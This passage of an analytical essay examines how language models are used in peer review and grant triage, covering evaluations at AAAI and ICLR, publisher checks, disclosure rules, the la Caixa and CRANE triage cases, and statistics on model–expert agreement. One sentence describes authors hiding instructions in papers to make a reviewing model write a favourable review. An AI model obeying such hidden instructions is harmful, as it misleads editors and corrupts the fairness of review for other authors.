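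Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted flaws. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had a model make 783 damaging changes, one at a time, such as weakening an experiment or introducing a mistake into a proof. The AAAI system identified 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for the same model given a single prompt. It found 76.4% of the correctness flaws but only 44.8% of the significance flaws. In some cases the significance stage had detected the flaw, but the final review left it out.

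That is a good result for a cheap second reader, but a system that missed more than a third of the planted flaws cannot certify a paper as sound. The test also did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything would score well but be of little use to an editor.

Long reviews also take up editors' time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, which tested simpler systems, reports that GPT-5's reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words, while human reviews averaged 454. GPT-5 raised 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had mentioned, while a typical human reviewer raised 27% of those mentioned by colleagues. But the model made a median of 36 points per review, compared with 11 for people, and when the researchers compared equal numbers of points, it did about as well as a person. To get the full benefit of its advice on 100 papers, an editor would have to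 read nearly 350,000 words.

### A model that comments on reviews

A model can also advise reviewers about their own reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, tested this in a randomised experiment at ICLR 2025. They divided the papers into three equal groups in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for comments. An hour after a reviewer submitted an eligible review, the system checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms of the paper.

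The system used several copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two drafted comments, and others merged them, removed trivial or inaccurate ones and ordered the rest. Automatic tests then blocked comments that, for example, only repeated the review. Each review cost about 50 cents to process. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models from Meta. The system pointed to a table of Llama 2 results and asked whether it answered the question. The reviewer then decided to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead, which gave the authors a question worth answering.

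Of the 22,467 reviews selected for comments, 18,946 received them, and most of the rest needed none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the system because it omits selected reviews that were already good. But even if reviewers had revised none of the omitted reviews, the rate for the whole selected group would have been 22.4%, more than twice the control rate.

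The revisions seem to have improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen pairs in which the reviewer had adopted most of the comments, so the figure applies to reviewers who took the advice seriously. Most did not, and reviewers incorporated only 17.7% of all the comments. The system also rarely flagged misunderstandings of the paper, because to do so it had to quote a passage that proved the reviewer wrong. This rule prevented false accusations but limited help with what may be the most damaging fault in a review.

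The comments had no clear effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of those with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Average score changes did not differ significantly either. This result is attractive to supporters of advisory use, since authors got clearer reviews and the model did not noticeably shift the verdicts. It is less useful to an editor who hoped for more accurate verdicts.

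ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for computational linguistics conferences, has since tried a similar tool called REVAS. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* warns that the tool may flag good reviews and pass flawed ones.

### Publishers' checks before review

Publishers have mostly introduced automated advice before an editor looks for reviewers. Springer Nature, one of the largest academic publishers, described its tool in *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025). The tool runs quality checks and alerts editors to manuscripts that may be unsuitable, so that editors can hold them back from review. When the tool launched in January 2025, Springer Nature was testing it on more than 100 journals and over 100,000 submissions.

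The tool makes 14 checks, according to Knowledgespeak, a trade news service. They include checks for a statement on where readers can find the data, compliance with ethics rules for research on people and animals, and transparency about clinical trials. An editor can verify an alert in a few moments by looking for the missing statement, so these checks are among the safest uses of a model, provided that someone does look before returning the manuscript.

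Springer Nature is now moving towards advice on the review itself. Times Higher Education's *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool* (2026) reported in October that the two companies were developing a peer review assistant. They say it will relieve the strain of rising submissions while upholding editorial standards. Whether the assistant counts as advisory will depend on details such as whether it gives scores and when reviewers see its output.

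### Rules that require disclosure

Institutions that let reviewers choose their own models have less control over the advice reviewers receive, so they usually require disclosure. For its 2026 conference, ICLR backed its disclosure rule with penalties. Reviewers who repeated fabricated claims from a model, or broke confidentiality by giving it the paper, risked having all their own submissions rejected. ICLR also treated it as attempted collusion for authors to hide instructions in a paper asking a model for a favourable review. A reviewer whose model followed those instructions was also responsible.

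Disclosure alone did not prevent bad reviews. In November 2025, after many complaints about poor reviews that appeared to come from models, ICLR restated its rules and announced further steps. The disclosure "I used a language model" could come from a reviewer who corrected some grammar or from one who never opened the paper, so an area chair who reads it cannot tell how much weight the review deserves.

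ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires much more of reviewers who use a model for any part of a review. With the final review, they must submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Authors do not see this material, but senior organisers may check it. ICLR treats it as misrepresentation if a model wrote the original assessment or if the final review differs greatly from it. Because reviewers have to write an assessment anyway, the rule also gives them a reason to skip the model, and ICLR encourages them to submit their own assessment instead.

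The quantum information conference QIP, in its *Policy for AI in Reviewing*, lets reviewers rely on a model's analysis if they verify it independently, read and assess the submission themselves, and describe the kind and extent of help they had. The program committee sees this description when it discusses the paper. Reviewers may therefore use a model in ways that ICML's more permissive policy forbids, such as asking it for a paper's weaknesses. QIP's rule fits the advisory view closely, but it depends on reviewers verifying the analysis, which nobody else can observe.

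### Whether people defer to the advice

The most serious objection to advisory use is that people may accept a model's advice without judging it themselves. An editor with forty manuscripts and an hour to spare may reject a paper because the model's criticisms seem plausible, and the records would still show a human decision. If this happens often, the promise that people decide offers authors little protection.

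*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reviewers for the ICLR 2024 conference, writing about a year after ChatGPT appeared, used a language model for at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews. To get this figure, the researchers ran a commercial detector on the reviews and subtracted the rate at which it wrongly flagged reviews from before ChatGPT. Among reviews of the same paper, the assisted ones gave scores 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale.

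They then matched each paper that had exactly one assisted review with a paper on a similar subject that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were identical. The papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

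A small change in scores can therefore affect who is accepted, but the study does not show that reviewers deferred to the model. Reviewers who use a model may already be more generous or less sure of the subject. The detector also could not show whether the reviewer or the model had formed the verdict.

Later work makes it look less likely that reviewers simply defer to the model. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4o review papers by itself. For papers written without much help from a model, assisted reviews scored 0.24 points higher than unassisted reviews of the same paper, mainly because they were more lenient toward weak work. GPT-4o scored a sample of such papers from 2025 about 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers did. If most assisted reviewers had simply copied a score from a model like GPT-4o, the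 0.24-point gap would have been much closer to 1.6.

The same study found signs of help from a model in about 49% of the 2025 reports in which area chairs recommended a decision. Among papers with similar reviewer scores, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the chair's report was assisted. A further test gives reason to doubt that the model was steering chairs towards acceptance. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted 19.1%, while the chairs had accepted 46.5%. Its decisions also agreed less often with chairs who had used a model (68.9%) than with those who had not (76.9%).

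So the chairs do not appear to have followed the model's verdicts. Perhaps many had already decided and used the model only to write up their reasons. They may also have used other models or asked different questions, so this evidence is indirect. It also concerns only verdicts, and a reviewer who rejects the model's conclusion can still overlook weaknesses the model did not list.

AAAI's survey seems to offer more direct, though limited, reassurance. Only 13.8% of responding committee members said that the model's review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not, but people are poor judges of what influenced them. About nine in ten of these responses also came from ordinary reviewers, who saw the model's review after writing their own or, if the paper had failed in the first phase, only after the decision. Senior committee members and area chairs,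 who had the model's review when they made their decisions, gave only 117 and 12 responses respectively.

A better test would give randomly chosen reviewers advice containing a deliberately false criticism and count how many repeated it. An experiment designed for NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigns consenting reviewers to work without a model, with one they can use freely, or with one that offers structured guidance. Area chairs who do not know which condition applied then assess the reviews. Because the system records every exchange, researchers can see whether a criticism first came from the reviewer or the model. But the design does not include deliberately false criticisms, so researchers cannot as easily learn how reviewers respond to bad advice.

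### Keeping the human judgement independent

Institutions can reduce the risk that people defer to the model without waiting for these results. The simplest precaution is to have people write their assessment before they see the model's. AAAI did this for reviewers, and ICLR's newer rule has a similar effect because it requires an original assessment. Reviewers can still change their minds, but an organiser can compare the two versions and ask what prompted the change.

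AAAI could have extended this protection to the people who decided which papers went forward. A senior committee member could read the two human reviews, record a provisional recommendation and only then open the model's review. This would add a few seconds per paper. The conference could then count how often the model's advice changed a recommendation and check whether the advice was right in those cases.

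Withholding the model's scores also helps keep the decision with people. If a model rates a paper 4 out of 10, that number influences every later discussion of the paper, and people can't check it the way they can check a written criticism, such as a claim about an equation. The model's comments can still convey a verdict through their tone or the number of weaknesses they list, so withholding scores works best when people have formed their own view before reading them.

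Another approach is to give the advice only to authors, before they submit, as ICLR did with a Google tool for its 2027 conference. ICML had used the same tool in January 2026 to comment on about 4,500 papers, and NeurIPS also offered it that year. Authors know their work well enough to recognise a mistaken criticism, and they can fix a real fault before it counts against them. Reviewers then judge the improved paper without seeing the model's comments.

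These designs all save reviewers little time. A reviewer who must read the whole paper and write an assessment before seeing the model's advice has already done most of the work. The AAAI-26 pilot replaced no reviewers, and the conference still needed a committee nearly three times as large as the year before. Advisory review may help an overloaded journal make better decisions, but the journal would have to let a model influence which submissions people read at all to reduce the reading substantially.

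## The view that models may rank and reject submissions

Under the third view, a model may reduce how much experts read by deciding which submissions they see. In the mildest version, the model ranks the submissions and editors start at the top. In a stronger version, the model picks out weak submissions, and people check them before rejecting any. Some people would go further and let the model reject submissions without a human check.

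### The case for letting a model reject

The main argument for this view is the recent growth in applications to funders. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 funders around the world, which received on average 57% more applications in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The researchers think AI contributed significantly, but say some of the changes may have other causes.

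If a funder's budget stays the same, a 57% rise in applications cuts a 20% success rate to less than 13%. Experts must then read 57% more proposals for the same number of grants, and reviewers are hard to find. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) cites a personal communication that people turn down nine out of ten review requests from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. At that rate, a funder that wants three reviews per proposal must send about 30 invitations for each one. A model that correctly removed ten hopeless proposals would save the funder about 300 invitations and 30 reviews.

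Supporters can also argue that the usual comparison with a full panel of experts is unfair to a triage model, which would often replace an editor or a funder's staff member who has a few minutes for each submission and may know little about its subject. Even full reviews of grant proposals are unreliable. Sandström and Thelwall cite studies of major funders in which different reviewers' scores often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4. A hurried first look is unlikely to do better. So a model could be worse than a panel and still improve on an institution's current triage.

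This is the best argument for the view, but an institution can rely on it only if it has measured how well its current triage works. UKRI, for example, is only now testing triage and desk rejection by its own staff.

A model also applies the same instructions to the first proposal and the four-hundredth, whereas an editor gets tired. But a model that undervalues a certain kind of study will probably do so every time. If several funders use the same model, an applicant could be rejected by all of them for the same bad reason. Two careless editors will make different mistakes, so a good paper that one rejects may get past the other at the next journal.

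Early rejection can also help applicants. A researcher whose proposal has no chance is better off hearing so in a week than in six months, and one whose paper is rejected early can revise it and send it elsewhere sooner. But this benefits only people whose work the experts would have rejected anyway, because for everyone else the rejection is a mistake. A fast rejection is also less useful if it comes without reasons, because the applicant will then send the same weak proposal to the next funder.

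### Ways to save expert time without a model

A shortage of experts does not by itself justify rejection by a model, because institutions have other ways to cope. UKRI has tried distributed peer review, in which applicants also assess one another's proposals. Each application adds a reviewer, so capacity grows with demand. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* says that a pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%. But applicants have a motive to mark down their rivals, so a funder has to design the scheme to prevent this.

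Another option is to limit how much each person can submit. NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. Meg Patterson, a public health researcher at Texas A&M University, points out that journals cannot easily copy this. There are thousands of them, and publishers cannot track how many papers an author has sent elsewhere.

Funders can manage their reviewing load without a model more easily than journals can. A funder controls who may apply and can require applicants to review in return. A journal that tried either would risk losing authors to its competitors, so it has a stronger reason to consider using a model for a faster first sort.

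### Proposals from researchers

The *Management Science* discussion paper by Bhargava and colleagues proposes that journals use a model to review submissions before human reviewers see them. Each journal would set up its own model to suit its methods and standards. The model would criticise every paper on arrival, and the authors would either reply or withdraw. They could not revise the paper at this stage. Human reviewers would then receive the paper, the model's criticisms and the reply.

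Bhargava and colleagues would not let the model reject papers or even recommend acceptance or rejection, and people would remain responsible for every decision. But they expect the model's review to help editors desk-reject clearly unsuitable papers faster. Some authors would presumably withdraw their papers after reading the review, and the journal might need fewer reviewers per paper.

To show when this last saving is possible, they add a language model's review to their model of reports as noisy signals. Suppose reviewers give the language model's review a weight of w and their own reading a weight of 1 − w. If the language model's review has error variance A and the average of the human reviewers' own readings has error variance B, the editor's final estimate has error variance w²A + (1 − w)²B. Adding reviewers reduces B but not A, because all the reviewers have read the same language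 model's review and share its mistakes.

In the paper's main example, three reviewers working without a language model give the editor an estimate with an error variance of 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer and divides the same total time between the other two, whose average has a variance of 0.598. The language model's review is much less accurate, with a variance of 2. If the reviewers give it a weight of 20%, the combined variance is 0.04 × 2 + 0.64 × 0.598, or about 0.463, which is slightly lower than that of three reviewers without the model.

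The improvement is only about 3%, and it depends on how much weight the reviewers give the model. With the same figures, the new arrangement beats three people only if that weight is between about 15% and 31%. At 50%, the error variance rises to 0.65. At 100%, where the model decides alone, the variance is 2, more than four times that of the human panel. These numbers are invented, and a better model would widen the range. But they show why evidence that a model helps as one voice among several doesn't justify letting it reject papers alone.

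A proposal from Texas A&M would give the model more authority. Patterson and Jay Maddock, a colleague at the university's School of Public Health, published it in the *American Journal of Health Promotion*. Journals would divide papers by study design, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026). A model would review simpler studies, such as cross-sectional surveys (which question a group of people at one point in time) and systematic reviews of earlier research. These papers would appear in a companion journal or be labeled as AI-reviewed. People would review experiments, studies that follow participants over time, qualitative research, meta-analyses and papers about methods.

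Authors would consent to review by the model, which would run on a closed system that did not keep their manuscripts or train on them. People would periodically review a random sample of the machine-reviewed papers, and the journal would use any disagreements and later corrections to adjust the system. Maddock and Patterson want the model tailored to particular study designs and validated against human reviews.

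Patterson accepts that the machine-reviewed tier would be second class in some ways. That is partly the purpose, since hiring and promotion committees could then reward demanding research over a long list of easy papers. Patterson also concedes that authors could flood the lower tier with machine-written studies, but argues that journals are already flooded and that the two tiers would contain the problem.

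Dividing submissions by study design lets authors know in advance who will judge their work, and no one has to trust a model's opinion of a paper's quality to decide where it goes. But a paper with a simple design can still be important. Doctors may change how they treat patients because of a systematic review, and a missed error there could do more harm than one in a small experiment. The boundary between designs is also unclear, because many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools results from several studies. A journal that adopted the scheme would do better to consider the consequences of an error as well as the design.

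For grants, researchers have mostly suggested narrower roles. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, concludes that six models' scores agreed too weakly with experts' scores for the models to replace experts on the final panel. But Yusuf suggests that the scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick desk rejection, or replace one human reviewer. Sandström and Thelwall likewise see a possible role for models in triage or breaking ties.

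A model's error can do much more harm in triage than in tie-breaking. When a panel has two equally good proposals and money for one, either choice is defensible, though a lottery would also break the tie without favouring the same kind of proposal every time. In triage, an error can eliminate a proposal that the panel would have ranked near the top. A model that agrees only weakly with experts may still recognise very poor proposals, but a funder needs to test that directly, because a correlation over all proposals does not measure it.

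### How the "la Caixa" Foundation rejects proposals

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona already uses models to help reject applications for biomedical research grants. Sandström and Thelwall, who think it was the first funder to use them in reviewing, describe its procedure, citing a 2024 paper by Carbonell Cortés and others. Models score the proposals, and two human experts quickly review those with the lowest scores. The foundation rejects a proposal if both experts also judge it weak. Otherwise, the proposal rejoins the others for full review, in which three experts write detailed reports.

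The news report *When AI rejects your grant proposal* says the foundation made the change partly because reviewers complained about low-quality and immature proposals. It gives these figures for one annual round.

| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Received | 714 |
| Flagged by the models as having a low chance | 122 |
| Reinstated by the two experts | 46 |
| Rejected without full review | 76 |
| Sent to full review | 638 |
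| Funded | 34 |

The models flagged 17% of the proposals, and the experts reinstated 38% of those. If the foundation had let the models decide alone, it would have turned away 46 proposals that at least one expert thought deserved a full review. The reinstatement rate is also somewhat reassuring, because experts who simply deferred to the models would not have overruled them so often.

The experts may still have been wrong to reinstate the 46 proposals. The foundation funded 5.3% of the proposals that reached full review, so if the reinstated ones were typical, two or three of them would have won a grant. If none did, the models may have been more accurate than the experts who overruled them. A funder that uses this procedure should follow the reinstated proposals to the end of the round and publish the result.

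Rejecting 76 proposals early saved the foundation a modest amount of reviewing. It avoided 228 detailed reviews, about 11% of the 2,142 otherwise needed, but experts had to do 244 quick reviews. The net saving is about 8% if a quick review takes a fifth as long as a detailed one, and 5% if it takes half as long. Sandström and Thelwall also describe the reduction in reviews as small.

The foundation could save more time by flagging more proposals, but the additional proposals would have higher scores, and the experts would probably reinstate a larger share of them. Dropping the quick reviews would also save more time, but it would remove the protection that makes the procedure defensible. Suppose the models and each of the two experts would wrongly judge one good proposal in five to be weak. If their mistakes were independent, all three would misjudge the same good proposal in only one case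 in 125. The risk is higher in practice because an unusual method or a badly written summary may lead all three to underrate a proposal.

The two experts would also be less independent if they knew that every proposal they received had a low score. A funder can avoid this by mixing in proposals that the model rated highly, without telling the experts which they are. Adding 30 highly rated proposals to 122 flagged ones would require 60 more quick reviews. The funder would also learn whether its experts judge proposals on their merits or assume that any proposal they are asked to check is weak.

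The foundation's models also differ from a chatbot with a scoring guide in where their standards come from. According to the news report, the foundation trained its system on successful past applications so that it would favour proposals with a higher chance of funding. Standards drawn from the foundation's own decisions are relevant to the institution, but a model trained on past winners can also learn the tastes and mistakes of past panels. If a funder decides to support a new field, its old decisions are a poor guide to what it now wants, and it will have to retrain the model or send proposals in that field straight to human reviewers.

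### How CRANE rejected half its applications

CRANE, a network of cybersecurity researchers in the UK, used a model with much less human involvement. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, funds the network, and CRANE distributes some of the money through its own competitions. In a call for pilot projects, CRANE (2026) offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. Applications closed on 31 July, and applicants were to hear by 11 September.

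Page eight of the nine-page call stated, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable within CRANE for their reviews, that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions, and that any use of AI would keep proposals confidential. CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, the web page that advertised the competition, gave the topics, funding and dates but did not mention AI in the assessment, so applicants had to open the full document to learn about it.

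On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half of the applications before any person saw them. Academics were dismayed. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE had committed to reviewing every application again.

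CRANE's warning to applicants did not describe what happened. "Initial assessment" could mean checking the word count or drafting notes for a reviewer. The rest of the call also suggested a limited role of that kind, since it said that an award panel would consider applications after review, rank them by quality and identify those that were not fundable. But AI ruled out half of them first. Those applicants had no reviewer, so the promise that reviewers would answer for their reviews did not help them.

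The early cut also limited the panel's choices among the remaining proposals. Under the call, the panel had to consider the balance of topics and could favour early-career researchers to break ties. If the model had rejected most proposals on one topic, the panel could not have restored the balance. It also could not have used a tie-break to favour early-career researchers whose proposals the model had already rejected.

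CRANE could easily have used a procedure like la Caixa's, because reading the rejected proposals would not have taken long. The call limited the largest proposals to 4,000 words, or about 16 minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. Suppose that CRANE received 100 applications of that length and the model flagged 50. Having two people read each of the 50 would have taken about 27 hours in total, and CRANE planned to recruit a college of reviewers from its members.

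The triage also ended up delaying the results. CRANE's commitment to a new review became public more than three weeks after applicants should have had their results. Projects under the call could last up to nine months and were expected to finish by June 2027, so the longest needed to start at the beginning of October. Unless CRANE extends its timetable, some winners will have less time for their research.

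One research topic in the call was how to avoid automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily) and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI. The applicants were therefore unusually well qualified to see what was wrong with the procedure.

### How UKRI's rules and plans compare

UKRI's policy for its own competitions, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, is close to the ERC's principle of non-delegation. It bars reviewers and panel members from using generative AI for anything except improving the language of a review. They may not enter any part of the application into a tool or use one to understand, summarise or evaluate the content. UKRI says it chooses assessors for their expertise and values their knowledge and judgement.

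The policy is written for individual assessors and contains much less on what a funding body may do with a model before any assessor is involved. Its section on UKRI's own responsibilities covers only guidance for applicants and penalties for misconduct. A reviewer who asked a model to summarise one proposal would break the rules, but the policy has no specific provision for an organisation that uses a model to reject dozens. A funder that wants to prevent delegation needs a rule for itself as well as for its reviewers, and should extend that rule to any network that distributes its money.

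UKRI's plans for its own competitions are more cautious than CRANE's triage. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures to speed up decisions and reduce the burden on reviewers, as part of a plan to at least halve processing times by 2031. It will test triage by its staff, including desk rejection, and is working on triage with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland. It will also use distributed peer review more widely.

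The first step with AI is a shadow run, in which an institution runs a model on past or current submissions without letting it affect decisions. UKRI's Metascience Unit, which studies how to fund research well, will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI has also given the Open University £106,000 to study the use of AI in reviewing grants. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* says the researchers have access to both funded and unfunded applications. They will simulate panels and measure how AI affects the consistency and speed of decisions and reviewers' workload.

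Access to the unfunded applications is important because most of the proposals a triage model screens will fail. Comparing the model's decisions with past ones can't settle whether a rejected proposal deserved money, since the panels made mistakes too, but it can identify disagreements for experts to review. Applicants lose nothing in such a comparison if the model turns out to be poor, whereas CRANE's mistakes affected applicants from the start.

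### Notice, criteria and appeal

La Caixa and CRANE both used models to find weak proposals. The main difference is that la Caixa's experts read every proposal before the foundation rejected it, whereas no human read the proposals CRANE rejected. A funder therefore has to justify more than its model's accuracy. Even if CRANE's model chose the same half as a panel would have, the applicants had good reason to complain that they had not received the assessment the call described.

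A funder can avoid that complaint by saying plainly what the model may do. It could write, "AI may reject your application before a person reads it." This warning is unwelcome, but it lets researchers decide whether to spend weeks on a proposal. It should appear on the main page of the call, along with the criteria the model applies and the largest share of applications it may reject. A funder that is reluctant to publish it should probably reconsider the screening procedure.

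Maddock and Patterson propose that journals ask authors for consent as well as give them notice. Consent is worth having only if authors can realistically refuse. An author who can get human review by waiting an extra month has a real choice. If the alternative is to wait a year or submit to another journal, the author's agreement shows little more than that the journal gave notice.

The criteria need as much attention as the notice. CRANE's call listed seven, including research quality and novelty, value for money and whether the team could deliver the project, but gave them no weights. A panel can settle the weights as it discusses particular proposals. If a model makes the first cut without set weights, it applies its own, which nobody at the funder has approved.

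Weights also determine who is harmed by an early cut. A proposal might score 9 out of 10 for novelty and 4 for deliverability because a young researcher has an original idea but a thin work plan. A panel might fund it with a request to revise the plan, as CRANE's call allowed. A model that averages the two scores gives it 6.5, below a routine proposal that gets 7 for both. If the cut-off is 6.8, the proposal is rejected before the panel can ask for the revision.

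The applicant is often the person best placed to notice a model's mistake, but CRANE's call did not mention an appeal. Its applicants got a new review after press coverage and a public backlash, which most people can't count on. CRANE reconsidered every application, which avoided comparing proposals that had been through different procedures, but applicants who had passed the triage had to compete again.

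An appeal works best if the institution gives the model's specific reasons, since a low score alone gives the applicant nothing to answer. If the stated reason is that the proposal "lacks a risk plan", the applicant can point to the page that contains one, and a member of staff can check it in a minute. The institution also has to let a person overturn the decision without rerunning the same model, which may well repeat its mistake.

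Appeals cannot replace having a person read a submission before it is rejected. Experienced researchers with support from a university office are more likely to appeal than first-time applicants, whether or not their proposals are better. An institution that corrects only the errors that applicants contest therefore tends to help people who already have advantages.

Bhargava and colleagues avoid some of this problem by inviting every author to reply before the human review begins. A funder could add this step to la Caixa's procedure by sending each flagged applicant the model's criticisms and allowing a week to answer in 300 words. The two experts would then read the proposal and the reply together. In a round like la Caixa's, this would add 122 short replies, about 37,000 words in all, and delay the flagged proposals by a week. The experts could begin full reviews of the other 592 during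 that week.

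## How well model scores match expert judgement

A funder that uses a model to reject applications needs to know how many good ones it will lose, which depends on how closely the model's ranking matches that of experts. Researchers have also tested whether models find real errors and whether people find their written reviews useful. A model can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another, so evidence that authors like its reviews does not justify using it to reject their papers.

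### Ranking grant applications

The best evidence on grants comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, by Thelwall, Pride and colleagues. Six models scored 2,267 applications made to two UK research councils in four open calls in 2023. Outside reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 6. Selection panel members had then read the reviews and scored the shortlisted applications from 0 to 10.

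The models received the funders' published criteria as instructions. Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best. It scored every application ten times, using differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the four funding calls.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Model and the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
| Model and a single reviewer | 0.19 |
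| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Model and the panellists' average | 0.17 |
| Model and a single panellist | 0.14 |
| One panellist and another | 0.38 |

The model's scores correlate at 0.19 with a single reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers, so the model is slightly worse than a second human reviewer at predicting the first reviewer's score. Its correlation of 0.26 with the average of several reviewers' scores is not comparable with the 0.24. Averaging partly cancels out reviewers' individual quirks, so almost any screener will correlate more strongly with the average than with one reviewer.

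The model's scores agreed much less with the panel's. In one funding call from EPSRC, the engineering council, panellists' scores correlated at 0.51 with each other and at only 0.18 with the model's. Part of this gap may be because the panellists had all read the same reviews before scoring and the model had not.

Thelwall and colleagues also express the result as a choice between two applications. Always picking the one Gemma scored higher would agree with the reviewers' average scores 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

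Gemma's scores were also very close together. In the first EPSRC call, their standard deviation was 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the reviewers' average scores. If Gemma's scores followed a bell curve and a funder ranked applications by them, scoring 0.1 higher would move an application in the middle of the ranking past about 70 of the other 523.

These results probably understate what a funder could achieve. UKRI protected applicants by keeping their applications on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could use only open models small enough to run there, which are far less capable than the leading commercial models. UKRI also supplied only the sections on vision and approach, so the models had to judge the team and the budget without reading what the applicants wrote about them. Still, a more sophisticated model does not guarantee closer agreement with experts. Two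 models that reason at length before answering did worse than Gemma. Thelwall and colleagues also cite a study of applications to a physics facility, in which correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool.

### Swedish fellowship applications from 1994

Sandström and Thelwall obtained similar results from much older applications, made in 1994 for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. The applications are well known because Wennerås and Wold used them in 1997 to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. Funders usually keep applications confidential, but Swedish law gives the public access to official documents.

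Sandström and Thelwall scanned 142 applications, translated the Swedish ones into English and told the models to judge them by the standards of 1994. Expert panels had scored the research question, the method and the applicant's competence. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with a rank correlation of 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers.

Gemma achieved this correlation from titles and summaries alone. When it read the full applications, the correlation fell to 0.24. The sample is small and the difference may be due to chance, but it raises doubts about what the scores measure, since a summary rarely shows whether a method will work. Sandström and Thelwall suggest that models scoring journal articles may pick up on topics or methods that experts in a field tend to value. If so, a model could agree with experts on average because it favours the topics they value, yet be unable to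 tell sound projects on those topics from unsound ones.

Agreement was also higher between models (0.34 on average) than between models and experts (0.22). A funder should therefore be careful about treating agreement among three models as confirmation, because the models may share the same biases.

Models may be better at rough sorting than at fine grading. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports that several models, given only titles and abstracts, accurately distinguished articles that experts had recommended from others, especially after further training on examples. They struggled to reproduce the experts' finer ratings. This is mildly encouraging for triage, which needs only a rough sort, but a funder still has to know what it would lose by relying on one.

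### How many good applications a model would reject

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications and wants to fund the 100 that its experts would rank highest. To save time, it has a model rank all 1,000 and rejects the lower half without human review. Rejecting half at random would lose 50 of the experts' top 100 on average, and the model should lose fewer.

Assume that the experts' scores and the model's scores each follow a bell curve, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume also that their correlation is r and that they are related in the same way for weak and strong applications. If the experts give an application a score of x, the model's score is rx on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The funder rejects the application if the model's score is below 0, which happens with probability Φ(−rx/√(1 − r²)), where Φ(z) is the share of this bell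 curve that lies below z.

With a correlation of 0.26 between model and expert scores, the model rejects about 32 of the experts' top 100 applications. The experts' scores for these applications are all above 1.28 and average about 1.76. For an application at that average, the model's expected score is 0.26 × 1.76, or 0.46, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The cut-off of 0 is about 0.47 standard deviations below the expected score, and about 32% of a bell curve lies below that point. Averaging the probability over all scores above 1.28 also gives 32%. With a correlation of 0.6, the model rejects about 10 of the top 100.

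The same method can estimate how well human screeners would match the experts' ranking. Suppose that ranking comes from the average of three reviewers' scores, and any two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.24, as in the study by Thelwall and colleagues. A fourth reviewer's scores would then correlate with that average at 0.24 × √3/√(1 + 2 × 0.24), or 0.34. The averages of two separate groups of three reviewers would correlate at (3 × 0.24)/(1 + 2 × 0.24), or 0.49.

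| Who or what rejects the lower half | Correlation with the experts' average | Rejected from the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | 0 | 50 |
| The best model tested by Thelwall and colleagues | 0.26 | 32 |
| One more human reviewer | 0.34 | 26 |
| Three more human reviewers | 0.49 | 17 |
| A model that agrees much more closely | 0.60 | 10 |

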